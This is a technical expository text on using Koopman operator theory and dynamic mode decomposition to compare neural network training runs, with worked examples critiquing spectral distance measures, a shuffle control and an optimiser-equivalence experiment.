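All ten runs use the same batch order so that differences in order don't lead them to different minima. Redman, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2021), in *An Operator Theoretic View on Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, describe earlier findings that two copies of a freshly initialised network can reach different minima if they receive the data in different orders. The test error rises and then falls along the straight line between those minima. If the copies start receiving different orders later in training, they tend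 to reach minima with no such rise between them.

A fixed order also makes training deterministic, as the pruning paper points out, but the update rule still changes from step to step because each update uses a different batch. The fit uses a single matrix to describe all these updates. Pooling the ten runs doesn't average out the batch noise, because it is nearly the same in all of them.

To check that the copies stayed in one basin, Redman and colleagues divided each copy's final test loss by that of the original network. The ratios clustered around 1, which makes a large divergence unlikely. But different minima can have the same loss, as when two networks differ only in the order of their hidden units. The distance between the copies' weights would be a more direct check, since the ten runs begin with their units in the same order.

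Multiplicative noise leaves a weight of zero at zero, so nine altered copies of the start (1, 0) would all still miss the second component. Random initialisation almost never produces an exact zero, but small weights receive very small changes. The changes are also small compared with the motion of training. In the equally steep problem, adding a run from (1.001, 0.999) to one from (1, 1) reveals a second direction, but its signal is less than a thousandth as strong as the first direction's. A later step that discards weak directions could easily remove it.

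When Wang and colleagues adapted the fully connected experiments in 2026, they used fresh random seeds instead of altered copies, reasoning that all seeds are samples from the same initial distribution. This suits their method, which follows distributions of outputs, but it means they no longer tried to keep the runs in one basin.

### Choosing the window

Components appear in a recording only while they are changing noticeably. After 20 updates of the two-weight problem, θ₁ is about 0.12 and θ₂ is about 0.00004, so a recording that begins there captures almost only θ₁. A slow component, with an eigenvalue of 0.999 for example, loses less than a tenth of its size in 100 updates, and a little noise can make it look constant or even growing.

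Redman and colleagues chose different windows for different types of network. For the fully connected networks, they used a whole epoch (one pass through the training data), which was 1,000 updates. For the convolutional networks, they divided the first epoch into windows of 100 updates, and for the transformers, they used the first 100 updates of training. A fit over 1,000 updates averages over far more change in the network than a fit over 100.

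There is no accepted rule for where a window should begin. Dogra and Redman used the same start and end points for every network in their 2020 experiments and left a better rule to future work. They suggested that a run has reached a basin of attraction once all its eigenvalues lie on the unit circle, but a run would meet this criterion well after entering the basin. The two-weight run, with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.6, is inside its basin from the first update, but its recording would meet the criterion only when the weights had almost stopped moving.

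### Reducing the dimension

A matrix that advances n recorded quantities has n² entries. The transformers in the 2024 experiments have more than 65,000 output weights, so a full matrix would have over four billion entries. Redman and colleagues first used principal component analysis to find the combinations of weights that vary most over the recording, and kept the top ten.

Ten combinations captured most of the variation, but a combination that captures little variation may still be important. Drmač, Mezić and Mohr (2017), in *Data driven modal decompositions*, warn against discarding components because they carry little energy, since the energy of a measurement depends on its units. Recording a quantity in milliwatts instead of watts makes its numbers a thousand times larger. Network weights have no physical units, but a layer with large weights can still dominate the strongest combinations,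 even though a small movement elsewhere may have a greater effect on what the network computes.

### Adding delays

The loss of the two-weight problem is one number with two components in it. No single multiplier can reproduce the series, since the loss falls by a factor of 0.45 at the first step, 0.52 at the second and 0.61 at the third. Time-delay embedding gets round this by treating successive values as one vector, here (L(t), L(t+1)). The next loss is then a fixed combination of the two:

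L(t+2) = a L(t+1) + b L(t)

The first three losses give one equation, 0.58725 = 1.125a + 2.5b, which many pairs of a and b satisfy. The fourth loss adds 0.35903 = 0.58725a + 1.125b. Solving the two equations gives a = 1.17 and b = −0.2916. A component that shrinks by the factor λ at each step must satisfy λ² = 1.17λ − 0.2916, so λ is 0.81 or 0.36.

Delays can also compensate for unrecorded weights. In the network with two weights in a row, two successive values of w₂ leave at most two possible values for w₁, and a third value of w₂ is usually enough to tell which is correct. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that enough successive values of a typical observable identify the state of a smooth deterministic system. The loss in the two-weight problem is not typical in this sense because of its symmetry, and stacking more losses never reveals the signs of the weights.

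When a fit uses several runs, both vectors in each successive pair must come from the same run. In a test on known optimisers, Redman and colleagues ran each optimiser for 100 steps from 25 starting points and recorded two variables. With four delays, each vector holds five successive values of both variables, or ten numbers. Each run therefore supplies 95 pairs of successive vectors, and the 25 runs supply 2,375.

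### Fitting the matrix

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) puts the recorded vectors side by side in a matrix X and their successors in the same order in a matrix Y. It then looks for the matrix A that makes AX as close as possible to Y, by minimising the sum of the squared errors. The solution is

A = YX⁺

where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, which equals the ordinary inverse when X has one. The eigenvalues of A are the estimated Koopman eigenvalues.

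For the weights in the example, three snapshots are enough. The columns of X are (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.6), and those of Y are (0.9, 0.6) and (0.81, 0.36). X is invertible, and multiplying Y by its inverse gives

A = [0.9  0; 0  0.6]

with the rows separated by a semicolon. Nobody had to tell the procedure that the two weights evolve separately.

For the run from (1, 0), the second row of X is zero, so no inverse exists. The data then do not determine how A should act on θ₂, and the pseudo-inverse sets the undetermined entries of A to zero. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0. The 0 is due only to the missing data, though it could be mistaken for a component that vanishes in one step.

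In real training, the weights normally settle at values other than zero. If the minimum in the example were at (3, 2), the recording would contain a constant part as well as the two decaying ones, and its eigenvalues would be 1, 0.9 and 0.6. A 2 × 2 matrix has only two eigenvalues, so it can't represent all three. Recording a constant as an extra observable solves the problem, and so does adding a delay. An eigenvalue near 1 in a fitted spectrum often comes from this constant part.

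### Truncating the rank

Long vectors of weights usually contain far fewer independent patterns than numbers. The singular value decomposition writes X as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions, the matrix Σ holds their strengths (the singular values, in descending order), and V records how each direction varies from snapshot to snapshot. Truncated DMD keeps the k strongest directions and calculates the small matrix

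S = UₖᵀYVₖΣₖ⁻¹

whose k eigenvalues stand in for those of A. A common rule is to keep every direction whose singular value exceeds some fraction ε of the largest. In most of the 2024 experiments, Redman and colleagues kept ten.

Truncation removes weak directions, which often contain mostly noise, but it can also distort the remaining eigenvalues. In the example, the singular values of X are about 1.77 and 0.17, so the second is just under a tenth of the first. With ε set to 0.1, the fit keeps only one direction, a mixture of θ₁ and θ₂, and returns the eigenvalue 0.77, which is a blend of the two weights' actual decay rates, 0.9 and 0.6.

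Later steps cannot recover a direction that truncation has removed. Drmač and colleagues show that the truncated part is safe to ignore only when the singular values drop sharply after the last one kept. If they decline gradually, the analyst must judge how many directions to keep, and different choices can produce different spectra.

### Finding spurious eigenvalues

An eigenvalue that corresponds to nothing in the system is called spurious. Drmač and colleagues complain that people often treat DMD as an off-the-shelf algorithm and trust its output, although it can produce spurious eigenvalues even when the data come from repeated multiplication by a matrix. Their improved version, DMD-RRR, which Redman and colleagues used in 2024, makes three changes.

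It first divides each snapshot and its successor by the length of the snapshot. Without this step, the late snapshots of a decaying run have little influence on the fit, and truncation may discard what they contain. But very small snapshots may be mostly noise, and scaling gives that noise the same weight as good data. Drmač and colleagues call this "noise laundering".

The second change is a residual for each eigenvalue λ and its eigenvector v, which has length 1:

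r = ‖Av − λv‖

If the pair is exact, the residual is zero. The method calculates r from the recorded data without forming the large matrix A. For the blended eigenvalue of 0.77, the residual is about 0.15, so in this example a true eigenvalue must lie within about 0.15 of 0.77, and 0.9 does. When the eigenvectors of A are far from perpendicular, the guaranteed distance can be much larger than the residual.

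Finally, DMD-RRR can keep an eigenvalue and search the retained directions for a vector that gives it a smaller residual. This improves the modes and helps to decide which eigenvalues to trust. *A Koopman Operator-Based Prediction Algorithm and its Application to COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), a later forecasting paper, found that selecting eigenvalue-vector pairs with small residuals was the key to choosing good modes.

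This residual can miss a poor fit to training data. Its derivation assumes that some matrix A maps every snapshot exactly to the next. When no such matrix exists, the calculation tests each eigenpair against the least-squares matrix, which may describe training poorly. If the fit uses more snapshots than recorded quantities and discards no directions, every eigenvalue has a residual of zero.

For example, in the loss series without delays, the best single multiplier for the four losses is about 0.47, which is neither 0.81 nor 0.36, yet its DMD-RRR residual is exactly zero. The residuals would also be exactly zero in the test on known optimisers, which has ten quantities and 2,375 pairs, if the fit kept all ten directions.

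A second kind of residual goes back to the data. Sakata, Miyauchi and Kawahara (2026), in *Understanding Latent-Dimension Scaling in Dynamical-System Learning through Spectral Reliability*, use it to examine learned models of chaotic systems. For an estimated eigenfunction g and eigenvalue λ, it compares the value of g after each step with λ times its value before:

residual² = Σ |g(y) − λg(x)|² / Σ |g(x)|²

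Here x is a recorded state and y is its successor. For the multiplier 0.47, this residual is about 4%, so it does show that something is wrong. It is zero for the two eigenvalues found with delays. Redman and colleagues report neither kind of residual for their training runs and give no cutoff for accepting eigenvalues. Their main safeguard was keeping a small number of modes.

Even a nearly perfect fit can give inaccurate eigenvalues if the eigenvectors are close to parallel. The earlier momentum example, with its repeated eigenvalue of 0.9, follows the rule θ(t+1) = 1.8θ(t) − 0.81θ(t−1). If noise changes the second coefficient from 0.81 to 0.8101, the eigenvalues become 0.9 ± 0.01i. An error of 0.0001 has moved them by 0.01 and introduced an oscillation that the training does not have. Repeating the fit with a slightly different window, rank and number of delays shows which eigenvalues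 change little, and those deserve more trust.

### The settings used in 2024

Redman and colleagues adjusted the procedure to each architecture. LeNet and ResNet-20 in the table are convolutional networks for images, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Systems | Groups of runs | Window | Recorded quantities | Delays | Modes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known optimisers with two variables | 25 starting points on a grid | 100 steps | Both variables | 4 | At most 10 |
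| Fully connected networks on MNIST, with 5, 10 or 40 hidden units | 25 initialisations per width, 10 runs each | 1 epoch (1,000 updates) | Output weights | 64, 32 or 8 | 10 |
| LeNet on MNIST and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 3 initialisations per network, 10 runs each | 100 updates within the first epoch, or each of 20 epochs | Output weights | 8 | 10 |
| Transformers on modular addition | 20 initialisations, 10 runs each | First 100 updates, or 200 in a control | 10 principal components of the output weights | 32 | 10 |

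For the fully connected networks, Redman and colleagues used 64 delays with 5 hidden units, 32 with 10, and 8 with 40, so the product of delays and hidden units is always 320. Each hidden unit has ten output weights, which gives vectors of about 3,200 numbers at every width. They chose the delays to keep the vector lengths equal. They write that they fixed the ratio of delays to hidden units, but that ratio ranges from 12.8 to 0.2.

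The drawback is that the fits use different lengths of history. One vector covers 64 updates of the narrowest network and only 8 updates of the widest. This can matter in a noisy fit that keeps only ten modes, although it would not in a noiseless linear system if both fits had enough delays. Stacking 64 values of a component that barely changes makes it 8 times as strong, while stacking 8 values makes it 2.8 times as strong. A component with the eigenvalue 0.6 gains a factor of only 1.25 either way, because it soon dies out. The longer history therefore gives slow components almost three times as much weight when the fit is truncated.

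Some of the difference between the spectra of narrow and wide networks could come from this setting rather than from training. The vectors do not need equal lengths, since every fit ends with ten eigenvalues. One could give all widths the same number of delays, or first reduce every network to ten principal components, as Redman and colleagues did with the transformers. Repeating the comparison either way would show how much the result depends on the length of history.

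### Can a linear model predict training?

All this assumes that a linear model can describe training reasonably well over the chosen window. Two papers from June 2020 tested this by predicting weights.

Dogra and Redman fitted a separate matrix to the weights entering each unit, because a matrix for the whole network would have taken more computation than ordinary training. On a small network that solves differential equations, prediction was 98 times faster than training with Adam, 132 times faster than with Adagrad and 141 times faster than with Adadelta. All three optimisers adapt the step size of each weight. These figures apply only to the part of training that the prediction replaced.

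Accuracy varied more than one would expect from the speeds. With Adadelta, every prediction lowered the loss, and a predicted step was typically equivalent to one real step. With Adam, 84% of the predictions lowered the loss, and a predicted step was typically equivalent to 0.85 of a real one. On a larger network trained on MNIST, every prediction lowered the loss, and the speedup was 15 times. That network's predicted weights followed the general trend of the real ones but not their noise.

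In *Accelerating training in artificial neural networks with dynamic mode decomposition*, Tano, Portwood and Ragusa (2020) trained a network of about 2.9 million parameters to estimate how a pollutant spreads through the air. They repeatedly recorded 14 steps of Adam, fitted a matrix to each layer, used the matrices to predict the weights 55 steps ahead, and resumed training from there. By the end, the error on both training and test data was about 100 times lower than after the same number of epochs of ordinary training. But each run took 1.41 times as long, mostly because of the time spent moving weights in and out of the network. They had estimated 1.07 from a theoretical count of operations.

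This result is better evidence that the jumps are a useful optimisation trick than that they forecast training accurately. The error was much lower than Adam's after the same number of steps and jumps. If the jumps had merely reproduced what Adam would have done, the error could have been that much lower only if the extra distance helped. Tano and colleagues needed the jumps to move the weights somewhere with a lower loss, not necessarily to where Adam would have taken them. Longer jumps eventually made the error worse, as one would expect when a local trend stops holding.

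Pruning removes weights that a network can do without, commonly those closest to zero. In the pruning paper, Redman and colleagues instead used the fitted models to choose which weights to remove. They took the component with an eigenvalue near 1 as a forecast of the final weights and removed those forecast to be closest to zero. For ResNet-20, the sets of weights kept by the two methods overlapped by more than 95% on average during the first ten epochs, even when each method kept only one weight in 64. Accuracy after pruning was also similar.

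They take the overlap to mean that the largest weights early in training are already the ones that the current dynamics would make largest at the end. But a forecast that the weights will not change would give an overlap of 100%, so high agreement with ordinary pruning cannot show that the fitted model has captured any change in the weights. The lower overlap at epoch 20 is more interesting, but it does not show whether the forecast was right. One fit at that stage had eigenvalues of 1.000 and 0.075. The component with eigenvalue 0.075 almost disappears within two updates, so it is unlikely to describe slow progress in learning.

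A forecast of no change is a good minimum standard for any of these models, because weights and outputs usually change little from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues used this standard in 2026 for transformers learning modular addition. Their runs varied in weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. They fitted DMD to part of each window and predicted the rest one step at a time. Their observables summarised the probabilities that the network gave to correct answers, so the test did not directly measure how well DMD predicts weights.

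| Weight decay | Relative error of DMD | Relative error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.308 | 0.654 |
| 1 | 0.276 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.252 | 0.457 |

DMD gave the more accurate forecasts in all three settings. At a weight decay of 1, where these transformers grok, it reduced the error by only about a quarter, to 27.6%, which is large for a one-step forecast. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the result as a check that DMD is fitting more than noise, and do not recommend DMD as a general forecaster. Redman and colleagues report no comparable test for the output weights in their 2024 experiments.

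Sakata and colleagues start from the observation that spurious eigenvalues can appear even as the one-step error falls, and the two-weight example shows how. A model fitted to the loss without delays has a multiplier of 0.47 and a one-step error of 4%, compared with 53% for predicting no change. The model is excellent by that test, but it contains neither true eigenvalue. The mistake is obvious after ten updates, when the real loss is about 0.061 and the model predicts 0.0013, too small by a factor of nearly 50.

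## Measuring the distance between two spectra

Even when two runs follow equivalent rules, their fitted spectra almost never match exactly, because every recording is finite and most are noisy. Redman and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart two spectra are. It comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material with the least effort, such as filling a set of holes from heaps of earth. Here, the eigenvalues of one run are the heaps and those of the other are the holes.

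### Matching the eigenvalues

Suppose both spectra contain N eigenvalues, λ₁, …, λ_N and μ₁, …, μ_N. A matching σ pairs every λ with one μ and leaves none over. Its cost is the sum of the distances between partners in the complex plane, and the Wasserstein distance W is the cost of the cheapest matching:

W = min over all σ of Σ |λᵢ − μ_σ(i)|

The eigenvalues in the spectra {0.99, 0.60} and {0.90, 0.50} can be paired in two ways. Pairing 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.60 with 0.50 gives a total distance of 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19. Pairing 0.99 with 0.50 and 0.60 with 0.90 gives 0.49 + 0.30 = 0.79. W is the smaller total, 0.19, or 0.095 per eigenvalue.

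The same calculation works for complex eigenvalues. The momentum example had eigenvalues 0.9 ± 0.3i. Each is about 0.304 from both 0.95 and 0.85, so the distance between {0.9 + 0.3i, 0.9 − 0.3i} and {0.95, 0.85} is about 0.61.

Two spectra of ten eigenvalues each have 3,628,800 possible matchings, but linear sum assignment algorithms find the one with the smallest total distance between paired eigenvalues without trying them all.

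Redman and colleagues write the distance as W₂, which usually means the square root of the average squared distance, but the formula in their appendix adds unsquared distances. In the first example, the two versions give almost the same figure per eigenvalue, 0.0951 and 0.095. They differ more when one pair is much further apart than the rest, because squaring gives that pair extra weight.

An alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how much weight two distributions put on the same points. It is therefore infinite for two spectra with no eigenvalue in common, whether their eigenvalues differ by 0.01 or by 0.5. Redman and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because they expect larger differences between eigenvalues to mean larger differences in behaviour.

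### Why no single distance means "equivalent"

Redman and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how small W must be before one can conclude that two systems are conjugate. No single cutoff could work, because the same gap matters more in some parts of the plane than in others. In each row of this table, the two eigenvalues are 0.01 apart:

| Eigenvalues | Share of the component left after 100 updates |
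|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | Practically nothing in either case |
| 0.98 and 0.99 | 13% and 37% |
| 0.995 and 1.005 | 61% and 165% |

Errors in the fit can also change W much more than real differences do. The two recordings of the two-weight problem, started from (1, 1) and (1, 0), gave the spectra {0.9, 0.6} and {0.9, 0}, so W is 0.6 even though both follow the same update rule. Two one-parameter runs with eigenvalues 0.98 and 0.99 are not smoothly conjugate, yet W is only 0.01.

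### The shuffle control

To give the distance a scale, Redman and colleagues exchange eigenvalues between the two spectra at random and measure the distance again. They considered pooling all the eigenvalues and dealing them into two new sets, but this could give one set only slow components and the other only fast ones. Such unnatural sets would usually be further apart than the real spectra, which would make almost any two spectra look similar. Their shuffle control instead works on the matched pairs:

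1. Find the cheapest matching between the two spectra and its cost, W.
2. Toss a coin for each matched pair. On heads, both eigenvalues stay where they are. On tails, they change places.
3. Find the cheapest matching between the two new sets and its cost, W′.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 values of W′, and report the percentage that are greater than or equal to W.

Redman and colleagues expect a low percentage when the spectra are distinct and a higher one when they overlap.

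But W′ can never be greater than W, because W′ is the smallest distance that any matching gives in step 3, and the original matching is always available there. However the coins fall, the two members of each original pair end up in different sets, and swapping λ and μ does not change the distance between them, so the original matching still gives W. The reported percentage therefore counts only ties, which are the shuffles where no matching gives a smaller distance than the original one.

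Whether a shuffle produces a tie depends on how the eigenvalues interleave. In the example of {0.99, 0.60} and {0.90, 0.50}, exchanging 0.99 and 0.90 gives {0.90, 0.60} and {0.99, 0.50}, which are again 0.19 apart. Exchanging 0.60 and 0.50 also leaves the distance at 0.19, and exchanging both pairs swaps the two spectra. Every shuffle is a tie, so the control gives 100%.

Now take {0.900, 0.901, 0.902} and {0.903, 0.904, 0.905}, matched in order. Each eigenvalue is 0.003 from its partner, so W is 0.009. The coins can fall in eight ways:

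| Pairs exchanged | Resulting sets | W′ |
|---|---|---|
| None, or all three | {0.900, 0.901, 0.902} and {0.903, 0.904, 0.905} | 0.009 |
| Only the first, or only the other two | {0.901, 0.902, 0.903} and {0.900, 0.904, 0.905} | 0.005 |
| Only the second, or only the other two | {0.900, 0.902, 0.904} and {0.901, 0.903, 0.905} | 0.003 |
| Only the third, or only the other two | {0.900, 0.901, 0.905} and {0.902, 0.903, 0.904} | 0.005 |

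Two of the eight outcomes are ties, so the control should give about 25%. By this measure, the second pair of spectra is more distinct than the first, although the distance per eigenvalue is over 30 times smaller.

More generally, if we move every eigenvalue in both spectra a thousand times closer to 0.9, W falls to a thousandth of its value but the percentage doesn't change. All the distances shrink by the same factor, so the same matchings remain optimal and the same shuffles produce ties.

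For real eigenvalues matched in order, there is a simple rule. Draw a segment on the number line between the members of each pair. If two segments overlap, exchanging one pair but not the other makes a cheaper matching possible. If they are separate, their coin tosses do not affect each other. When N segments form c separate groups, the share of ties is

2^(c−N)

In the first example, both N and c are 2, which gives 100%. In the second, N is 3 and c is 1, which gives 25%. The only possible values are 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, apart from sampling error from using 100 shuffles.

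With ten eigenvalues, the smallest possible share is about 0.2%, which will usually appear as 0% in 100 shuffles. The spectra {0.900, 0.901, …, 0.909} and {0.910, 0.911, …, 0.919} have this minimum share, although their corresponding eigenvalues differ by only 0.01. A result of 0% is therefore not evidence of a large difference.

A result of 100% can also hide an important difference. In the earlier example, a run with the spectrum 0.9 ± 0.3i oscillates and a run with {0.95, 0.85} does not, but every shuffle is a tie. After one pair changes places, the original matching still has a total distance of 0.61, while the alternative has 0.70. Redman and colleagues hoped the control would penalise such mismatches, because an exchange can split a complex pair and reduce W′. The exchange does reduce W′ if both real eigenvalues are 0.5, for example, but not when they are as close to the complex pair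 as they are here.

They call the control imperfect and hope later work will estimate how much two systems diverge for a given difference between their spectra. Until then, W and a plot of the eigenvalues are more informative than the percentage.

### Testing for equivalence

Even a sound significance test could not show that two runs are equivalent by failing to find a difference. Such a test assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If the fits are noisy or there are few runs, the data will rarely contradict it even if it is false, so researchers could make equivalence easier to claim by collecting worse data.

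An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides how large a distance would be negligible, then has to show that the actual distance is smaller. Runs that differ only in their random seed can help to set this tolerance. Redman and colleagues calculated the 300 pairwise distances between 25 separately initialised networks, each with 40 hidden units. They wanted to find out whether different initialisations train equivalently, but the same calculation could show how much spectra vary when the architecture and optimiser stay the same.

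Suppose 95% of the distances between runs with different seeds in one setting are below 0.03 per eigenvalue. The researcher could fix 0.03 as the tolerance before making any comparison, train new networks in both settings, and measure the distances between the two groups. If the upper end of a confidence interval for the average distance is below 0.03, the settings are equivalent to within the tolerance. If the lower end is above 0.03, they differ by more than the tolerance. If the interval includes 0.03, the experiment needs more runs.

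The interval should come from resampling the seeds, not the pairs, because the 300 distances come from only 25 fits and so aren't independent. The tolerance also needs a limit that doesn't depend on the noise, because if results vary a lot between seeds, a tolerance based on that variation alone will be so wide that almost anything passes. The researcher could add a requirement about behaviour, such as that no slow component's halving time differs by more than 10%.

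Multiple seeds would also allow a better shuffle, which keeps each spectrum whole and shuffles the setting labels instead of exchanging individual eigenvalues. If the settings make no difference, the average distance between the two labelled groups should be about the same after shuffling. This shuffle can produce distances larger than the original, as a permutation test should, and it never creates an unnatural spectrum. It still tests only for a difference, so a claim of equivalence would also need the tolerance.

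### Comparing eigenspaces as well

Two different operators can have the same eigenvalues, and W between them is then zero. Mathematicians call a distance with this property a pseudo-metric. Germain, Flamary and colleagues (2025), in *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein Metric for Operator Representations of Dynamical Systems*, proposed a distance that is zero only when the operators are the same. It attaches to each eigenvalue its eigenspace, which records the observables that evolve at that rate, and matches the combined objects. The cost of matching one with another is

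w |r − r′| + (1 − w) d(V, V′)

Here r and r′ are rates, V and V′ are eigenspaces, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. The distance d compares V and V′ as points on a Grassmann manifold, a space whose points are subspaces. This distance is zero if the subspaces coincide and √2 if they are perpendicular lines. An eigenvalue that occurs several times receives proportionally more weight.

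The rate r is the eigenvalue's logarithm divided by the time between snapshots. Recording every second update instead of every update changes an eigenvalue of 0.9 to 0.81, but the rate is −0.105 per update in both cases. Redman and colleagues' distance between the two recordings would be nonzero.

Including the eigenspaces can separate two rules that have the same eigenvalues. Suppose one rule multiplies θ₁ by 0.9 and θ₂ by 0.6, while another multiplies θ₁ by 0.6 and θ₂ by 0.9. W is zero because their eigenvalues are the same. With w set to ½, matching equal eigenvalues gives 0.71 per pair, because their eigenspaces are perpendicular. Matching each weight with itself gives 0.20 per pair, half the difference between the rates of −0.105 and −0.511. The new distance is the smaller value, 0.20.

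This sensitivity isn't always desirable. The second rule is the first with its weights renumbered, so the two are conjugate. Reordering a network's hidden units also renumbers its weights. Germain and colleagues assume that both operators act on a common space of functions, and they did not design the metric to ignore changes of coordinates. The metric would suit comparisons between two windows of one run, or between slightly altered copies of one network, where each weight keeps its place. To compare networks with different seeds or widths, researchers would first need common observables, such as the probabilities that both networks assign to the correct labels of the same test images.

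Germain and colleagues tested their distance on a signal made of two oscillations, at 0.5 and 1 cycle per second. As they shifted one of the frequencies, their distance grew almost in proportion to the shift, while the eigenvalue-only distance rose and fell. When they changed the sampling rate, their distance stayed low and nearly constant, unlike the eigenvalue-only distance. They then used several distances to classify recordings from 14 collections of time series, including the movements of worms. Combining eigenvalues with eigenspaces gave better results than using either alone.

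None of these experiments involved neural network training. Classification also benefits from any information that separates the classes, even information that a test for conjugacy should ignore.

A theorem shows that the estimated distance approaches the true one as the number of samples grows. In the best case the theorem covers, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The proof assumes independent samples from systems in equilibrium. Successive weights of a network that is still learning are neither independent nor in equilibrium, so the theorem does not apply to training runs without further work.

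### Two optimisers with a known relation

Before applying their method to networks, Redman and colleagues tried it on two optimisers whose relation was already known, online gradient descent and online mirror descent. "Online" means that the loss may change from step to step, although here it stayed fixed. Mirror descent transforms the parameters, applies a gradient step to the transformed parameters, and transforms the result back.

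The transformation is the derivative of a chosen function R, called the regulariser. Redman and colleagues used the log barrier, R(x) = −log x, which rises to infinity as x approaches zero and so keeps x positive. Its derivative is −1/x.

If the steps become infinitely small, mirror descent turns into a continuous mirror flow. For a loss f and a learning rate η, the flow obeys

d(−1/x)/dt = −η f′(x)

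The left side equals (dx/dt)/x², so

dx/dt = −η x² f′(x)

Now write x = exp(u). Since u is the logarithm of x, its rate of change is (dx/dt)/x, which gives

du/dt = −η exp(u) f′(exp(u))

By the chain rule, exp(u) f′(exp(u)) is the derivative of f(exp(u)) with respect to u. So u follows ordinary gradient flow on the loss f(exp(u)), and the exponential function converts one flow into the other exactly. Without the factor exp(u), x would follow a different flow, dx/dt = −η x f′(x).

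Amid and Warmuth (2020) derived this example and others from a general theorem in *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent*. In one dimension, the theorem requires the square of the derivative of the change of variables to equal 1/R″(x). Here both are x². The relation interests optimisation researchers because f(exp(u)) need not be convex even when f is, so a problem that looks difficult in u may be easy in x.

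Amid and Warmuth left open the question of when the corresponding step-by-step algorithms stay close. With s = ηx f′(x), one step of each algorithm gives

mirror descent: x → x/(1 + s)

gradient descent on u: x → x exp(−s)

The two factors agree up to a term of about s²/2. For f(x) = tan x and a learning rate of 0.01, one step from x = 0.9 gives 0.8795 under mirror descent and 0.8793 under gradient descent. So the exponential function is only an approximate conjugacy between the algorithms that a computer runs.

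Ghai, Lu and Hazan (2022), in *Non-convex online learning via algorithmic equivalence*, gave a general bound on this error. Under their smoothness conditions, the two algorithms differ by at most order η^(3/2) after one step from the same point. In the log-barrier example, the difference is smaller, of order η². They wanted to carry a performance guarantee over from mirror descent to gradient descent, which only requires the algorithms to stay close, whereas conjugacy requires them to agree exactly after the change of coordinates.

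### The experiment

Redman and colleagues minimised tan x₁ + tan x₂, with each variable kept between 0.01 and 1. The learning rate was 0.01, and each fit pooled 25 runs of 100 steps with four delays. For comparison, they used the bisection method, which searches for a point where a function equals zero. It starts with one point where the function is negative and one where it is positive, evaluates the function at their midpoint, and substitutes the midpoint for whichever point gave the same sign. It then repeats this with the new pair.

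The fitted eigenvalues for mirror descent and gradient descent were all real and positive, and they overlapped closely. Bisection's spectrum included complex eigenvalues. In the shuffle control, 25% of shuffles tied when mirror descent was compared with gradient descent, and none tied when either was compared with bisection. Redman and colleagues conclude that the method recovered the known equivalence and distinguished bisection from both optimisers.

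They obtained a similar match between mirror descent and gradient descent on x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, without bisection, because that function is never negative.

The 25% figure is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. In their discussion, Redman and colleagues describe the two optimisers' spectra as identical, but identical spectra have a distance of zero before and after every shuffle, so the control would give 100%. For real eigenvalues, we expect 25% when the segments between matched eigenvalues form two fewer groups than there are segments, for example when three segments overlap in a chain and the others are separate. The percentage doesn't show how long any of the segments are. The plot of the spectra is better evidence, because the eigenvalues nearly coincide there.

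Bisection was also easy to tell apart from the two optimisers by looking at the trajectories. If its two end points start at −4/3 and 8/7, its successive midpoints for tan x are about −0.095, 0.524, 0.214, 0.060 and −0.018. The midpoint jumps across zero, and the loss can rise from one step to the next. *Mirror descent algorithms with logarithmic barriers* (2026) notes that the loss never rises along any mirror flow, and the two optimisers also reduce it steadily at this learning rate. Bisection has a larger state as well, because it needs both end points to determine the next step. This difference in dimension rules out full conjugacy.

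### Do these runs meet the theorem's conditions?

The theorem linking equal eigenvalues to conjugacy requires a stable fixed point and an invertible update rule, among other conditions, and the optimiser experiment does not satisfy them.

Since tan x increases over the whole allowed range, its minimum is at the edge, x = 0.01. The runs stop long before reaching it. Under mirror descent, a variable that starts at 0.1 is at about 0.091 after 100 steps, and one that starts at 0.9 is at about 0.39. They would need roughly 9,000 and 9,800 steps, respectively, to reach the edge. On x⁴, the variable that starts at 0.1 moves only to 0.09996.

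A longer recording would not solve the problem. When a step would take x below 0.01, both algorithms project it back to 0.01. A mirror step therefore maps every value between 0.01 and about 0.010001 to exactly 0.01, so the rule is not invertible there.

Without the edge, mirror descent approaches x = 0, where its linearisation has the eigenvalue 1. The theorem excludes this eigenvalue, and x shrinks more and more slowly instead of by a constant factor. In the other coordinates, u = log x tends to minus infinity, so gradient descent has no fixed point.

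Near zero, tan x has a slope of almost 1, so each mirror step adds about 0.01 to 1/x. This drift is nearly steady, and a steady drift allows any nonzero number to be a Koopman eigenvalue. Mezić finds smooth eigenfunctions built from exp(1/x) for the continuous system dx/dt = x², which is the same motion with the sign of x reversed. Multiplying the exponent by a constant changes the eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues DMD returned depend on the quantities recorded, the starting points and the window.

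The starting points did not match either. For mirror descent, Redman and colleagues combined the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for each variable. For gradient descent, they spaced five values of u evenly between −2.30 and −0.10, which correspond to x values of about 0.10, 0.17, 0.30, 0.52 and 0.90. This difference would not change the eigenvalues in a basin that satisfies the theorem, but it can affect a fit to a short stretch of slow movement.

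The 25 starts also provide less variety than one would expect from 25 runs. The loss and the limits treat x₁ and x₂ separately, so each variable moves independently of the other. Every run combines two of the same five curves, so all 2,375 pairs of vectors in each fit come from those curves.

The experiment shows that DMD can return similar eigenvalues for two closely related algorithms even when x is recorded for one and log x for the other. Redman and colleagues' 2022 work already contained a cleaner positive test, a pair of algorithms in which the exponential function converts one variable exactly into the other at every step. For the loss x², one algorithm multiplies its variable by 0.6 and the other raises its variable to the power 0.6, so both have a stable fixed point that meets the theorem's conditions.

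A harder negative test would compare mirror descent with itself at half the learning rate. Both runs would move smoothly and slowly downhill, without jumps that would distinguish them. If their fitted spectra overlapped as closely as those of mirror descent and gradient descent did, the original match would show little more than that both algorithms produce smooth, slow curves.

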